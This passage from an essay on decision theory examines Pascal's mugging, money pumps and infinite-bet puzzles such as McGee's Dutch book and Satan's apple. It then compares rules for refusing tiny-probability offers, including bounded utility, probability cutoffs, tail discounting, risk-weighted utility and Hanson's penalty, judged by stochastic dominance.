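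A natural reply is that the agent should remember what they gave up. In *There are no coherence theorems*, which discusses whether advanced AI systems would have to maximize expected utility, EJT proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than one they have already turned down. An agent who has turned down a sure 5 would then keep the long shot rather than trade it for a sure 4. The policy also protects the agent from the bookmaker who sells his bets one at a time, because buying the second bet would leave them with a sure −2 after they had turned down a sure 0.

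EJT argues that the policy never makes agents act against their preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agents know the offers in advance and can predict their own later choices. Suppose an agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, and C was worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so an agent who foresaw this would have kept A. Stochastic dominance is transitive, so the dominance-only agent meets the transitivity condition.

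Unexpected changes are harder to handle. Suppose the agent gives up the 5 units for the long shot, but the trader withdraws the long shot and offers a choice between 4 units and 3. The policy rules out both, although 4 is better than 3.

Gustafsson's more basic objection is that the 5 units are gone once the agent has made the first swap, so letting them influence the next choice is the sunk-cost fallacy. An agent who gave up 5 units for the long shot and an agent who received it as a gift now have the same two options, yet the policy lets only the second agent take the 4 units. Gustafsson also doesn't think the agent can escape the objection by caring about not being pumped. An agent can reasonably dislike losing a unit, but by the second step it can no longer get that unit back.

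Gustafsson locates the mistake in the first swap. An agent who ends up with 4 units should regret giving up the 5, but has no reason to regret the second swap, which replaced the long shot with something no worse. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent later does, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps the long shot. The dominance-only theory then has the odd consequence that an agent may swap 5 units for the long shot when nothing else is on offer, but not when someone has promised to take it back for 4.

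EJT's policy seems the better response for someone who already accepts the theory. It selects among choices that the theory permits, so adopting it means giving up little. However, dominance does not require an agent to adopt it, and someone who swaps twice has made no single choice that the theory forbids. The policy also does not rule out paying all thousand muggers, because by the standard of dominance, paying them all is never worse than anything the agent turned down.

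### Exchanging St. Petersburg tickets

Agents who maximize expected utility can also lose through a sequence of offers when payoffs are unbounded. Suppose Lin values an unplayed St. Petersburg ticket above any finite sum, and her ticket pays 16. A trader offers her a new ticket in exchange for the 16 plus another 100, and she accepts. When the new ticket pays 4, she trades the 4 plus another 100 for a third ticket. She would make this trade after every draw, losing another 100 each time and never keeping a prize.

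If Lin plans to exchange her first prize whatever it is, she faces the prospect of a fresh ticket minus 100, which is the same as the prospect of her original ticket minus 100. The plan to keep the first prize therefore stochastically dominates the plan to exchange it. But once she sees a particular prize, her preferences require the exchange. An agent guided only by dominance may keep the prize, since dominance gives no verdict between it and a fresh ticket at that price.

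Russell and Isaacs describe a case in which Lin loses money without making any exchange. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap tickets and add $100. The ride there and back costs $50, so Lin goes. On the porch she learns that the stranger's ticket pays only $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid.

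Foreseeing the offers doesn't fully protect Lin from loss. In another version, the stranger is coming to see her. He will tell her for free what her ticket pays, then offer to replace it with his ticket for $100. Lin predicts that she will accept, however much her ticket pays, and she thinks that accepting would be worse than losing $50. So she pays $50 to avoid the meeting and the free information, although she could have met him, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

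### McGee's endless list of bets

Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) makes the loss certain. According to *Trust in Bayes*, its argument is meant to show that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose utility is unbounded. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) retells the argument with a man named Ivan, who will toss a coin until it lands tails and offers an endless list of bets on when that happens. Here are the first four.

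| | Tails on toss 1 (1/2) | Tails on toss 2 (1/4) | Tails on toss 3 (1/8) | Tails on toss 4 (1/16) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | 21 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 45 | 0.0625 |
| All bets on the list | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 5 loses 46 if the first tails comes on toss 4, and the list continues this way. (Bet 1 also loses 1 if tails never comes, which has probability 0.) Every bet has a positive expected gain. But no matter when the first tails comes, one bet wins 1 unit less than the next bet loses, so someone who takes them all loses 1 unit for certain.

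The change from good bets to a sure loss is fairly gradual. Someone who takes only the first ten bets wins 3,069 units if the first tails comes on toss 10, breaks even if it comes later, and loses 1 if it comes sooner, which has a probability of about 99.8 percent. Someone who takes the first 40 has accepted a Pascal-type offer, with an almost certain loss of 1 unit in return for slightly less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning 3.3 trillion. As the agent adds bets, the expected gain rises towards 2 units while the chance of winning anything shrinks towards zero, and an agent who takes every bet on the list has no chance of winning.

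Declining every bet statewise dominates taking the whole list, but it does not dominate taking only the first 40 bets, or even the first 40 million. Comparing packages of bets by dominance therefore protects an agent only from taking the whole list.

Arntzenius and colleagues also recommend comparing complete packages. They think a series of good bets can make a bad package when the series is infinite, but they do not think Ivan's victim needs bounded utility. Bruno de Finetti had already questioned the corresponding assumption for ordinary bets. According to *Beyond Finite Additivity*, he pointed out that Dutch book arguments assume that a sum of fair bets is fair, which is strictly false for risk-averse people.

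To show that the trouble comes from infinity, Arntzenius and colleagues split Ivan's bets into small pieces and give each piece to a different person. Nobody risks more than a dollar, and each person's bet is good even if their utility is bounded, but Ivan still collects a dollar for certain. They compare this to an endless line of friends in which the person in position n hands n dollars to the person in front. That person also receives n + 1 dollars from the person behind, so everyone gains a dollar.

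### Satan's apple

Dominance reasoning can lead to disaster even when nothing is left to chance and every payoff is bounded. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

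Satan asks Eve to consider piece 1 on its own. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she must leave whether or not she takes piece 1, and taking it still gives her more apple. So taking piece 1 is better whatever she does about the rest. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and must leave.

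This kind of reasoning is sound when the options are finite in number. If your green trousers improve every outfit you could wear, the best outfit must include them. But Eve has no best selection, because taking infinitely many pieces is worse than taking none, and any finite selection is worse than the same selection with one more piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not always require agents to choose dominant options in infinite cases.

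This is awkward for the dominance-only theory because, for every complete selection of pieces, another dominates it, so Eve has no permissible choice. Someone would face the same problem if a mugger with unlimited powers let them name any finite prize. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational, so that asking for two extra years of life is better than asking for one. A defender of dominance could do the same, but would then need to say which dominated options are good enough.

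### Binding oneself to a plan

The puzzle changes if Eve has to decide about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself to a plan, she can take the first million pieces and no more. But if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of breaking the plan at each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost surely take infinitely many pieces and have to leave the Garden.

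Suppose instead that Eve cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice will not affect later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she must then take every piece. Planning to stop after a million would not help, because she would have the same reason to take the next piece when she got there. On their view, Eve is perfectly rational and suffers only because she cannot control her future self. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the general principle behind this defence, that bringing disaster only to agents who cannot bind themselves does not count against a rule. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares Eve to someone with intransitive preferences, because she is open to a money pump even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

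Gustafsson denies that rationality can require an agent to accept a ruinous series of trades. In his example, each trade adds more money, the agent can walk away by refusing the next one, and an agent who accepts every trade ends up paying. If rationality required the agent to accept them all, they could foresee this at the start. They would then be choosing between walking away with what they have and ending up with less. They should therefore walk away, which contradicts the assumption. This argument is convincing when a refusal ends the series, but it doesn't help Eve, because refusing piece 1 does not stop Satan from offering piece 2. If she expects to take infinitely many later pieces whatever she does now, she is still better off taking the first.

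Russell and Isaacs point out that nobody can blame Eve merely for choosing a selection of apple pieces that she could have improved, because every selection is worse than some other. Lin, however, had a good plan that no other plan dominated, which was to stay at home. They also reject the suggestion that Lin should settle on a plan and stick to it even when it starts to look bad. In their view, decision theory would then guide her in one special decision and in none afterwards.

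Sticking to a plan is easier to defend for the dominance-only agent than for Lin, who has to act against her preferences at the later stage. The dominance-only agent just has to choose one permitted option over another. For instance, a promise to keep the long shot never conflicts with a dominance verdict in the swap of 5 units for 4.

### Muggers who respond to policies

So far, the offers have not depended on how the agent tends to respond. But a mugger has little reason to threaten someone they know never pays. Suppose an agent can adopt a policy that muggers will learn about in advance, and that the threat is to cause 10¹⁵ units of harm unless the agent pays 5.

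| Policy | Muggers threaten only people who pay | A sincere mugger threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −5 | −5 |
| Refuse | 0 | −10¹⁵ |

If the agent is certain that all muggers belong in the first column, a policy of refusing dominates a policy of paying. Dominance therefore requires refusing, which it could not do for a single encounter. But if there is any chance that some muggers belong in the second column, dominance gives no verdict, because only the policy of refusing risks the enormous harm.

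Expected utility can still favour refusal if refusing deters enough threats. If each threat has a 10⁻¹² chance of being sincere, refusing it loses 1,000 units in expectation on a linear scale, while paying loses 5. A policy of refusal is therefore better if it reduces the number of threats by a factor of more than 200. An agent who would otherwise face 1,000 threats should refuse if they expect to face fewer than 5 under that policy. The mugger can undermine this by threatening a greater loss. If the threat is 10¹⁸ units, with the same chance of sincerity, refusal has to reduce the number of threats by a factor of more than 200,000.

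The argument therefore works only if muggers can find out the agent's policy before they choose a victim, and want payment enough to leave refusers alone. A reputation for refusing will not deter a mugger who enjoys carrying out threats, or one who threatens everyone because making threats takes little effort. A mugger might even seek out refusers to punish them. Most real muggers presumably just want money, but the agent is worried about the rare one with magic powers, and has very little evidence about what such a being wants.

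Deterrence also helps much less against promises than against threats, because the agent would rather not receive threats at all. A mugger who offers 10¹⁵ units for 5 may stay away from people who refuse, but then those people lose their chance of the prize. An agent who maximizes expected utility on a linear scale loses 995 units in expectation for each honest-looking offer that never comes.

Finally, the agent has to stick to the policy after a mugger has made his threat. Refusing cannot prevent the threat at that point, and even an evidential decision theorist already knows that the mugger has come. Refusing may still discourage future muggers if anyone is watching. Otherwise the agent, like Eve after her first million pieces, has a reason to abandon a plan that was worth making.

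## Rules that refuse, and whether they respect dominance

Dominance seldom forbids paying the mugger, so someone who thinks paying is a mistake needs another rule. That rule must limit how much the payoff counts, discount or ignore the small probability when the agent decides, or assign a lower probability to begin with that a large promise will be kept. The rule is hard to accept if it also makes the agent choose dominated options.

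### Bounded utility

Suppose an agent's utility for a payoff of x units, measured from a starting point of zero, is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k),

where k sets how slowly utility levels off. Each extra unit adds something, but utility never reaches 1. An agent who keeps c units has a utility of 1 − e^(−c/k). An agent who pays has nothing unless the mugger is honest, and even his largest prize has a utility below 1, so the expected utility of paying is less than p, the probability that he is honest. Keeping c therefore beats any promise when

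p < 1 − e^(−c/k), which is roughly c/k when c is small compared with k.

With k = 10⁹, the agent keeps 5 units whenever p is below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The running example's p of 10⁻¹² is far below this threshold, and the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The threshold has the same formula as the one for a Laplace background, with k in place of b. But below that threshold, dominance only permits refusal, while bounded utility requires it.

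The rule obeys stochastic dominance because utility rises with every increase in the payoff. It would not if utility stopped rising above some payoff. For example, an agent who counted every payoff above a billion as exactly a billion would be indifferent between a ticket for 1 billion units and a ticket for 2 billion.

The agent still pays if the mugger asks for little enough. With k = 10⁹, it will pay up to about 0.001 units for a 10⁻¹² chance of a vast prize. The mugger can't collect much more by asking in instalments, since all his prizes together can raise utility by at most 1, and only with the same 10⁻¹² probability.

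This function does not protect against threats, because below zero it falls faster and faster without limit. An agent who used it for losses, again with k = 10⁹, would give up about 72 billion units to avoid a 10⁻¹² chance of losing 100 billion. To refuse threats as well as promises, the agent needs a utility function that also levels off for losses. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, because further years of bad life do not seem to matter less and less. Such a limit also makes the agent seek risks when outcomes are very bad.

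Baker illustrates the benefit and the drawback with a utility function that levels off at 100 and −100. One option yields 10 with probability 0.99999 and 5 otherwise, while the other yields 5 with probability 0.99999 and a million otherwise. The second has the higher expected value, about 15 against 10, but its expected utility is only about 5, against 9.97 for the first, so the agent refuses it. However, the same agent prefers a 51 percent chance of 10,000 to a 49 percent chance of 100,000, because both prizes have a utility of almost exactly 100.

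A larger k makes this problem less severe, but the rule then accepts more muggers' offers. In the last column of the table, an agent can either save 10 billion lives for certain or gamble on saving 20 billion at the risk of saving nobody.

| k | The agent keeps 5 units against any promise if p is below | Highest risk of saving nobody the agent will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | about 0.005 | practically zero |
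| 10⁹ | about 5 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 10¹³ | about 5 × 10⁻¹³ | just under 1 in 2 |

In the last row, the agent treats the 20 billion lives sensibly but gives the running example's mugger his 5 units.

Bounded utility is also harder to defend when the payoffs are other people's lives. Baker quotes Bradley Monton's objection that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that their well-being matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. It is not clear why the millionth orphan should count for less, even though a person may care less about their own millionth happy year.

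*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows that bounded utility combined with an additive view of welfare can favour prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people. For example, suppose a billion people can each have 1 unit of welfare for certain, or a single coin toss can give them all 2.2 units on heads and nothing on tails. If expected welfare measures what is good for each person, the coin toss is better for everyone, because it gives each person an expected 1.1 units. An agent who applies the function above to total welfare, with k = 10⁹, still chooses the certain option, because its utility is 0.63 and the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.44.

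### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg problem, proposed in 1714 that people should neglect cases with a very small probability, a rule now known as Nicolausian discounting. In its simplest form, the agent drops every outcome whose probability is below some cutoff, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and maximizes expected utility. If the probability that the mugger is honest is below the cutoff, the agent treats paying as a certain loss and refuses at any positive price.

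According to Kosonen, Monton holds that agents ought to ignore small probabilities, while N. J. J. Smith holds only that they may. On Smith's view, then, an agent may either refuse the mugger or pay. Smith also suggests that the cutoff might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, in which case it would not cover the mugger's offer in the running example.

The proposed cutoffs differ enormously. The Comte de Buffon used 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, also from mortality figures. Monton treats the chance of 50 tails in a row as negligible and sets his cutoff at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks each person may choose their own. With Buffon's or Condorcet's cutoff, an agent would refuse to pay the mugger in the running example. With Monton's, an agent with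 a linear scale would have to pay, because 10⁻¹² is about 2,000 times the cutoff. Bostrom's Pascal would still refuse with Monton's cutoff, because his probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is just below it.

The simple rule violates dominance badly. Suppose a lottery has a million equally likely prizes, all different and all above 100 units, and the agent's cutoff is 10⁻⁵. Each prize has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the agent ignores every one. If ignored prizes count for nothing, the agent values the lottery at 0 and prefers a sure 1 unit, even though the lottery always pays more than 100. Rescaling the remaining probabilities does not help, because none remain.

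Pruss (2022) describes a similar game and considers a more charitable reading of the rule, on which the agent ignores possibilities only until their total probability reaches the cutoff. But the rule then needs to specify which possibilities to ignore first, because the game looks better if the agent starts with the worst prizes than if it starts with the best.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests another response, which is to group similar prizes before applying the cutoff. Ten groups of 100,000 prizes would each have a probability of 0.1, so the lottery would regain its value. The agent still needs a principle for forming the groups, and Pietro Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that no such procedure is satisfactory. As Baker summarizes the dilemma, ignoring small probabilities either fails to avoid fanaticism or leads to intransitive cycles.

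Monton would add dominance to the rule, so that the agent first discards dominated options and then ignores small probabilities. This correctly rejects the sure 1 unit. Beckstead and Thomas reply that the addition does not help when one option almost dominates another. If a single ticket in the million yields 0.99 instead of more than 100, the lottery no longer dominates the sure 1, and the agent chooses the sure 1 again.

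### Pennies and doom

Isaacs, in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), objects that ignoring small probabilities makes terrible lotteries look safe. In the example Baker takes from this criticism, a lottery carries a tiny chance of doom and otherwise pays a penny. An agent who ignores the chance of doom treats the penny as certain and accepts, so the same rule that has them refuse the mugger also has them risk doom for a penny.

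Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a related problem with excluding unlikely states. The agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one when both have the same small probability. Someone using Buffon's cutoff would pay nothing to reduce a risk of death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in a billion.

Isaacs also raises a problem about repeated choices. If the chance of doom is one in a million each time, an agent who accepts the penny a million times earns $10,000 and has about a 63 percent chance of doom. Smith and Monton answer that the agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, which makes the combined risk far too large to ignore.

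But the same answer can help muggers. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, an agent refuses any one of the thousand independent muggers in the previous section. Taken together, they have about a 10⁻⁹ chance of including an honest one, which is above the cutoff, so the agent would have to pay all of them. Someone who gives this answer therefore needs to say which choices belong together, without basing the grouping on which result is convenient.

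The need to group choices also arises when different people make them. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen imagines several defence systems that could each try to stop an asteroid at a small cost. Each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance of making a difference, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth.

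### Repairing the cutoff

Kosonen tests whether several versions of the rule respect dominance. The simplest version treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of $1 million as no better than nothing. An agent can avoid this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties. But even with tie-breaking, the rule violates dominance in the following case, where a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 and the cutoff is an unrealistically high 0.03.

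| | 1 to 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B statewise dominates, since it pays $90 more if the machine draws 50 and the same otherwise. But the agent ignores the chance of $100 in both options. After rescaling the remaining probabilities, A has a 0.5/0.99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, while B has a 0.49/0.98 chance, worth $5. The values aren't tied, so the agent chooses A. This happens because raising the prize for 50 from $10 to $100 makes the agent ignore that draw.

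The agent could ignore unlikely states instead of unlikely payoffs. They would then set aside 50 and 51 for both options, find a tie, and correctly break it in favour of B. However, this can produce a cycle. Suppose the agent ignores only states with probabilities below a cutoff of 0.02.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Second option | $10 | $10 | $10 |
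| Third option | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares the first two options, it has no reason to separate 1 from 2, so the chance of $1,000 counts and the first option beats the second, $20 to $10. The second option beats the third because the agent ignores the 1 percent chance of $1,000. But the third beats the first, because 1 and 2 are now separate states, each too unlikely to count. An agent can avoid cycles within a single choice by dividing up the states for all three options at once, but adding or removing an option can then reverse a preference between the others. Kosonen shows that each of the three versions of state discounting in the thesis violates statewise or stochastic dominance in some cases.

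Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulate, restores dominance. The agent orders each option's payoffs from worst to best and sets aside the extremes. A payoff is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the cutoff. The agent then compares expected values over the remaining payoffs, using the extremes only to break ties. In the million-prize lottery, this removes about ten prizes from each end and leaves an expected value above 100, so the agent correctly prefers the lottery to a sure 1. In the number-drawing case, A and B tie without the extremes, and the tie-breaker favours B.

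In the running example, an agent who uses tail discounting and considers the offer in isolation refuses the mugger whenever the cutoff is above 10⁻¹². But if the agent already has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, a vast prize does not count as extreme, so the agent has to take the mugger's offer into account. Background uncertainty can also make a long shot dominant, and any rule that respects dominance must then recommend it.

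Kosonen discusses another version that avoids this dependence on the background by ignoring unlikely large changes from the status quo. It refuses the mugger whatever else might happen to the agent. But it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance for exactly that reason. With a Laplace background of scale 10¹⁸, paying 5 units in the running example is dominant, while this version, with a cutoff above 10⁻¹², says to refuse. (A close relative that ignores unlikely extremes of total utility, instead of changes, keeps dominance and depends on the background much as tail discounting does.)

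Even when it respects dominance, tail discounting changes too abruptly at the cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under this rule, 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below the cutoff are no better than one life at a probability just above it. The rule also doesn't eliminate long shots. If the cutoff is 0.00001 and value is unbounded, then for any sure good, some finite prize at a probability of 0.000011 is better. Isaacs's penny lottery also remains a problem, because doom falls in the lower tail, which the agent ignores.

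Tail discounting also violates Independence, which says that if one option is better than another, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions should not change the ranking. Suppose the cutoff is 10⁻⁵, and the agent prefers a 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of 10¹⁵ units to a sure 5 units. Now suppose the agent gets the chosen option only if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. The chance of the large prize falls to 0.75 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the cutoff, so the agent ignores it and prefers a 50% chance of 5 units.

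This makes the agent vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose they hold the even chance of 5, and know that if the coin lands heads, a trader will offer to swap the 5 for the long shot. They foresee that they will accept, but they now prefer not to. They will therefore pay 1 unit to keep the trader away, although they could have turned down the swap for free. Kosonen concludes that this vulnerability seriously undermines the view.

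### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory adds a risk function, r, to probability and utility. The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r applied to the chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two payoffs, the value is

u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)],

where p is the chance of the high payoff. The function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and rises in between. With r(p) = p, the theory is the same as expected utility theory. A risk-averse agent might use r(p) = p², which makes an even chance of 10 units of utility worth 2.5 instead of 5.

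In the running example, squaring the probability turns 10⁻¹² into 10⁻²⁴. Paying then has a risk-weighted value of about 10⁻⁹ − 5, so the agent refuses. But if utility is linear, the agent will pay if the mugger promises more than 5 × 10²⁴ units. Squaring a probability p only raises the promise the mugger must exceed from 5/p units to 5/p².

Buchak's theory obeys stochastic dominance as long as utility and the risk function r both keep rising, because a better chance of reaching any level then adds to an option's value. Beckstead and Thomas explain that refusing every promise requires either an upper limit on utility or an r(p) that is 0 for small enough p. An upper limit brings back the problems of bounded utility, and the risk function is then no longer responsible for the refusal. If r(p) is 0 for small enough p, a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is worth nothing, which violates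 dominance. Tail discounting avoids this violation by giving small probabilities infinitesimal weight, which is enough to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas show that it is an extreme version of Buchak's theory.

Risk aversion also makes threats more effective. Suppose the mugger threatens a loss of 10¹⁵ units and has a 10⁻¹² chance of being sincere. An agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility values refusal at about −2,000, because the rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome. The agent would pay up to 2,000 units, twice as much as someone who maximizes expected utility.

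The agent's attitude to everyday risks also depends on background uncertainty. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) prove in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that, under plausible levels of background risk, no theory can respect stochastic dominance, account for that risk and still be risk-averse about small gambles. The result covers rank-dependent theories as well as expected utility.

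### Doubting large promises more

The remaining strategy changes the agent's beliefs rather than the decision rule. Robin Hanson proposes penalizing hypotheses that put the agent in an unusually powerful position. As LessWrong describes the argument, if one person can decide the fate of N others who have no similar power over that person, at most about one person in N can be in that position. The agent should therefore divide the prior probability of such a claim by roughly N.

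Suppose the mugger promises to save N lives, and the agent would give the story a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the penalty. The penalty divides this probability by N, so the promise is worth 0.001 lives in expectation, whatever N is. The agent refuses to give up anything worth more than that.

Because the penalty acts only on probabilities, an agent who combines it with expected utility still respects stochastic dominance. The penalty is also less arbitrary than simply declaring large promises improbable, since the argument for it gives a reason why powerful positions should be rare. But that reason concerns power over other people, so it doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's version, in which the mugger promises extra happy days to Pascal himself.

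A more general approach is to adopt a dogmatic prior, a starting distribution that makes every sufficiently large effect of one's actions extremely improbable. This covers promises of any kind, but critics can call it motivated reasoning, because the agent seems to adopt a belief for the convenient decision it leads to, when decisions should follow from beliefs. A defender can answer that every agent needs some prior before seeing any evidence, and that even a preference for simple hypotheses may have no deeper justification than its usefulness.

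A more serious objection is that such priors would resist strong evidence, but enough independent observations can overcome Hanson's penalty. Suppose an astronomer finds evidence that only she can deflect an asteroid that threatens 8 billion people. The penalty divides the initial probability by 8 billion. Thirty-three independent observations that each double the odds are enough to cancel that reduction, so she can still come to believe what her telescope shows. Even for a claim about 10⁵² future lives, about 173 such observations would cancel the penalty.

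The case of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives is very different. Suppose the mugger performs 1,000 independent feats, each a million times more likely if his claim is true. That multiplies the odds by 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is still far too little to offset the penalty. The agent may become convinced that the mugger has magic powers and still be practically certain that he cannot affect so many people. No evidence a person could gather in a lifetime would change this. The charge is therefore strong against the penalty as an account of belief, but it matters most for promises of a size that people have no other reason to consider. A dogmatic prior that gives large effects a probability of zero is worse, because no evidence can raise it.

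Knowledge-first decision theory is more responsive to evidence. As Baker describes it, an agent may ignore possibilities they know to be false, even if their probability is above zero. Someone who knows that the mugger has no godlike powers can treat payment as a sure loss. If he starts performing miracles, they may lose that knowledge and have to reconsider his offer. But while the agent ignores the state in which he is honest, a free chance at his prize looks no better than nothing. The rule therefore violates dominance unless the agent uses the ignored states to break ties, and that repair may fail in other cases, as it does for simple cutoffs.

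The table compares the rules for an offer that costs c and has probability p, considered without background uncertainty.

| Rule | Which offers the agent refuses | Stochastic dominance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Every promise, if p is below about c/k | Obeys | Near-indifference between very large goods |
| Simple cutoff | Every promise, if p is below the cutoff | Violates, even with a tie-breaker | Can prefer a sure 1 to a lottery that always pays over 100 |
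| Tail discounting | Every promise, if p is below the cutoff | Obeys | Ignores remote disasters and allows a money pump |
| Risk-weighted utility, with r(p) = p² and linear utility | Promises below about c/p² | Obeys | Larger promises still work, and threats work better |
| Hanson's penalty, with linear utility | Promises to save lives, if c exceeds a fixed small amount | Obeys | Evidence cannot overcome the penalty on the largest promises |
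| Knowledge-first theory | Every promise, if the agent knows it is false | Violates without a tie-breaker | Gives no protection when the agent lacks that knowledge |
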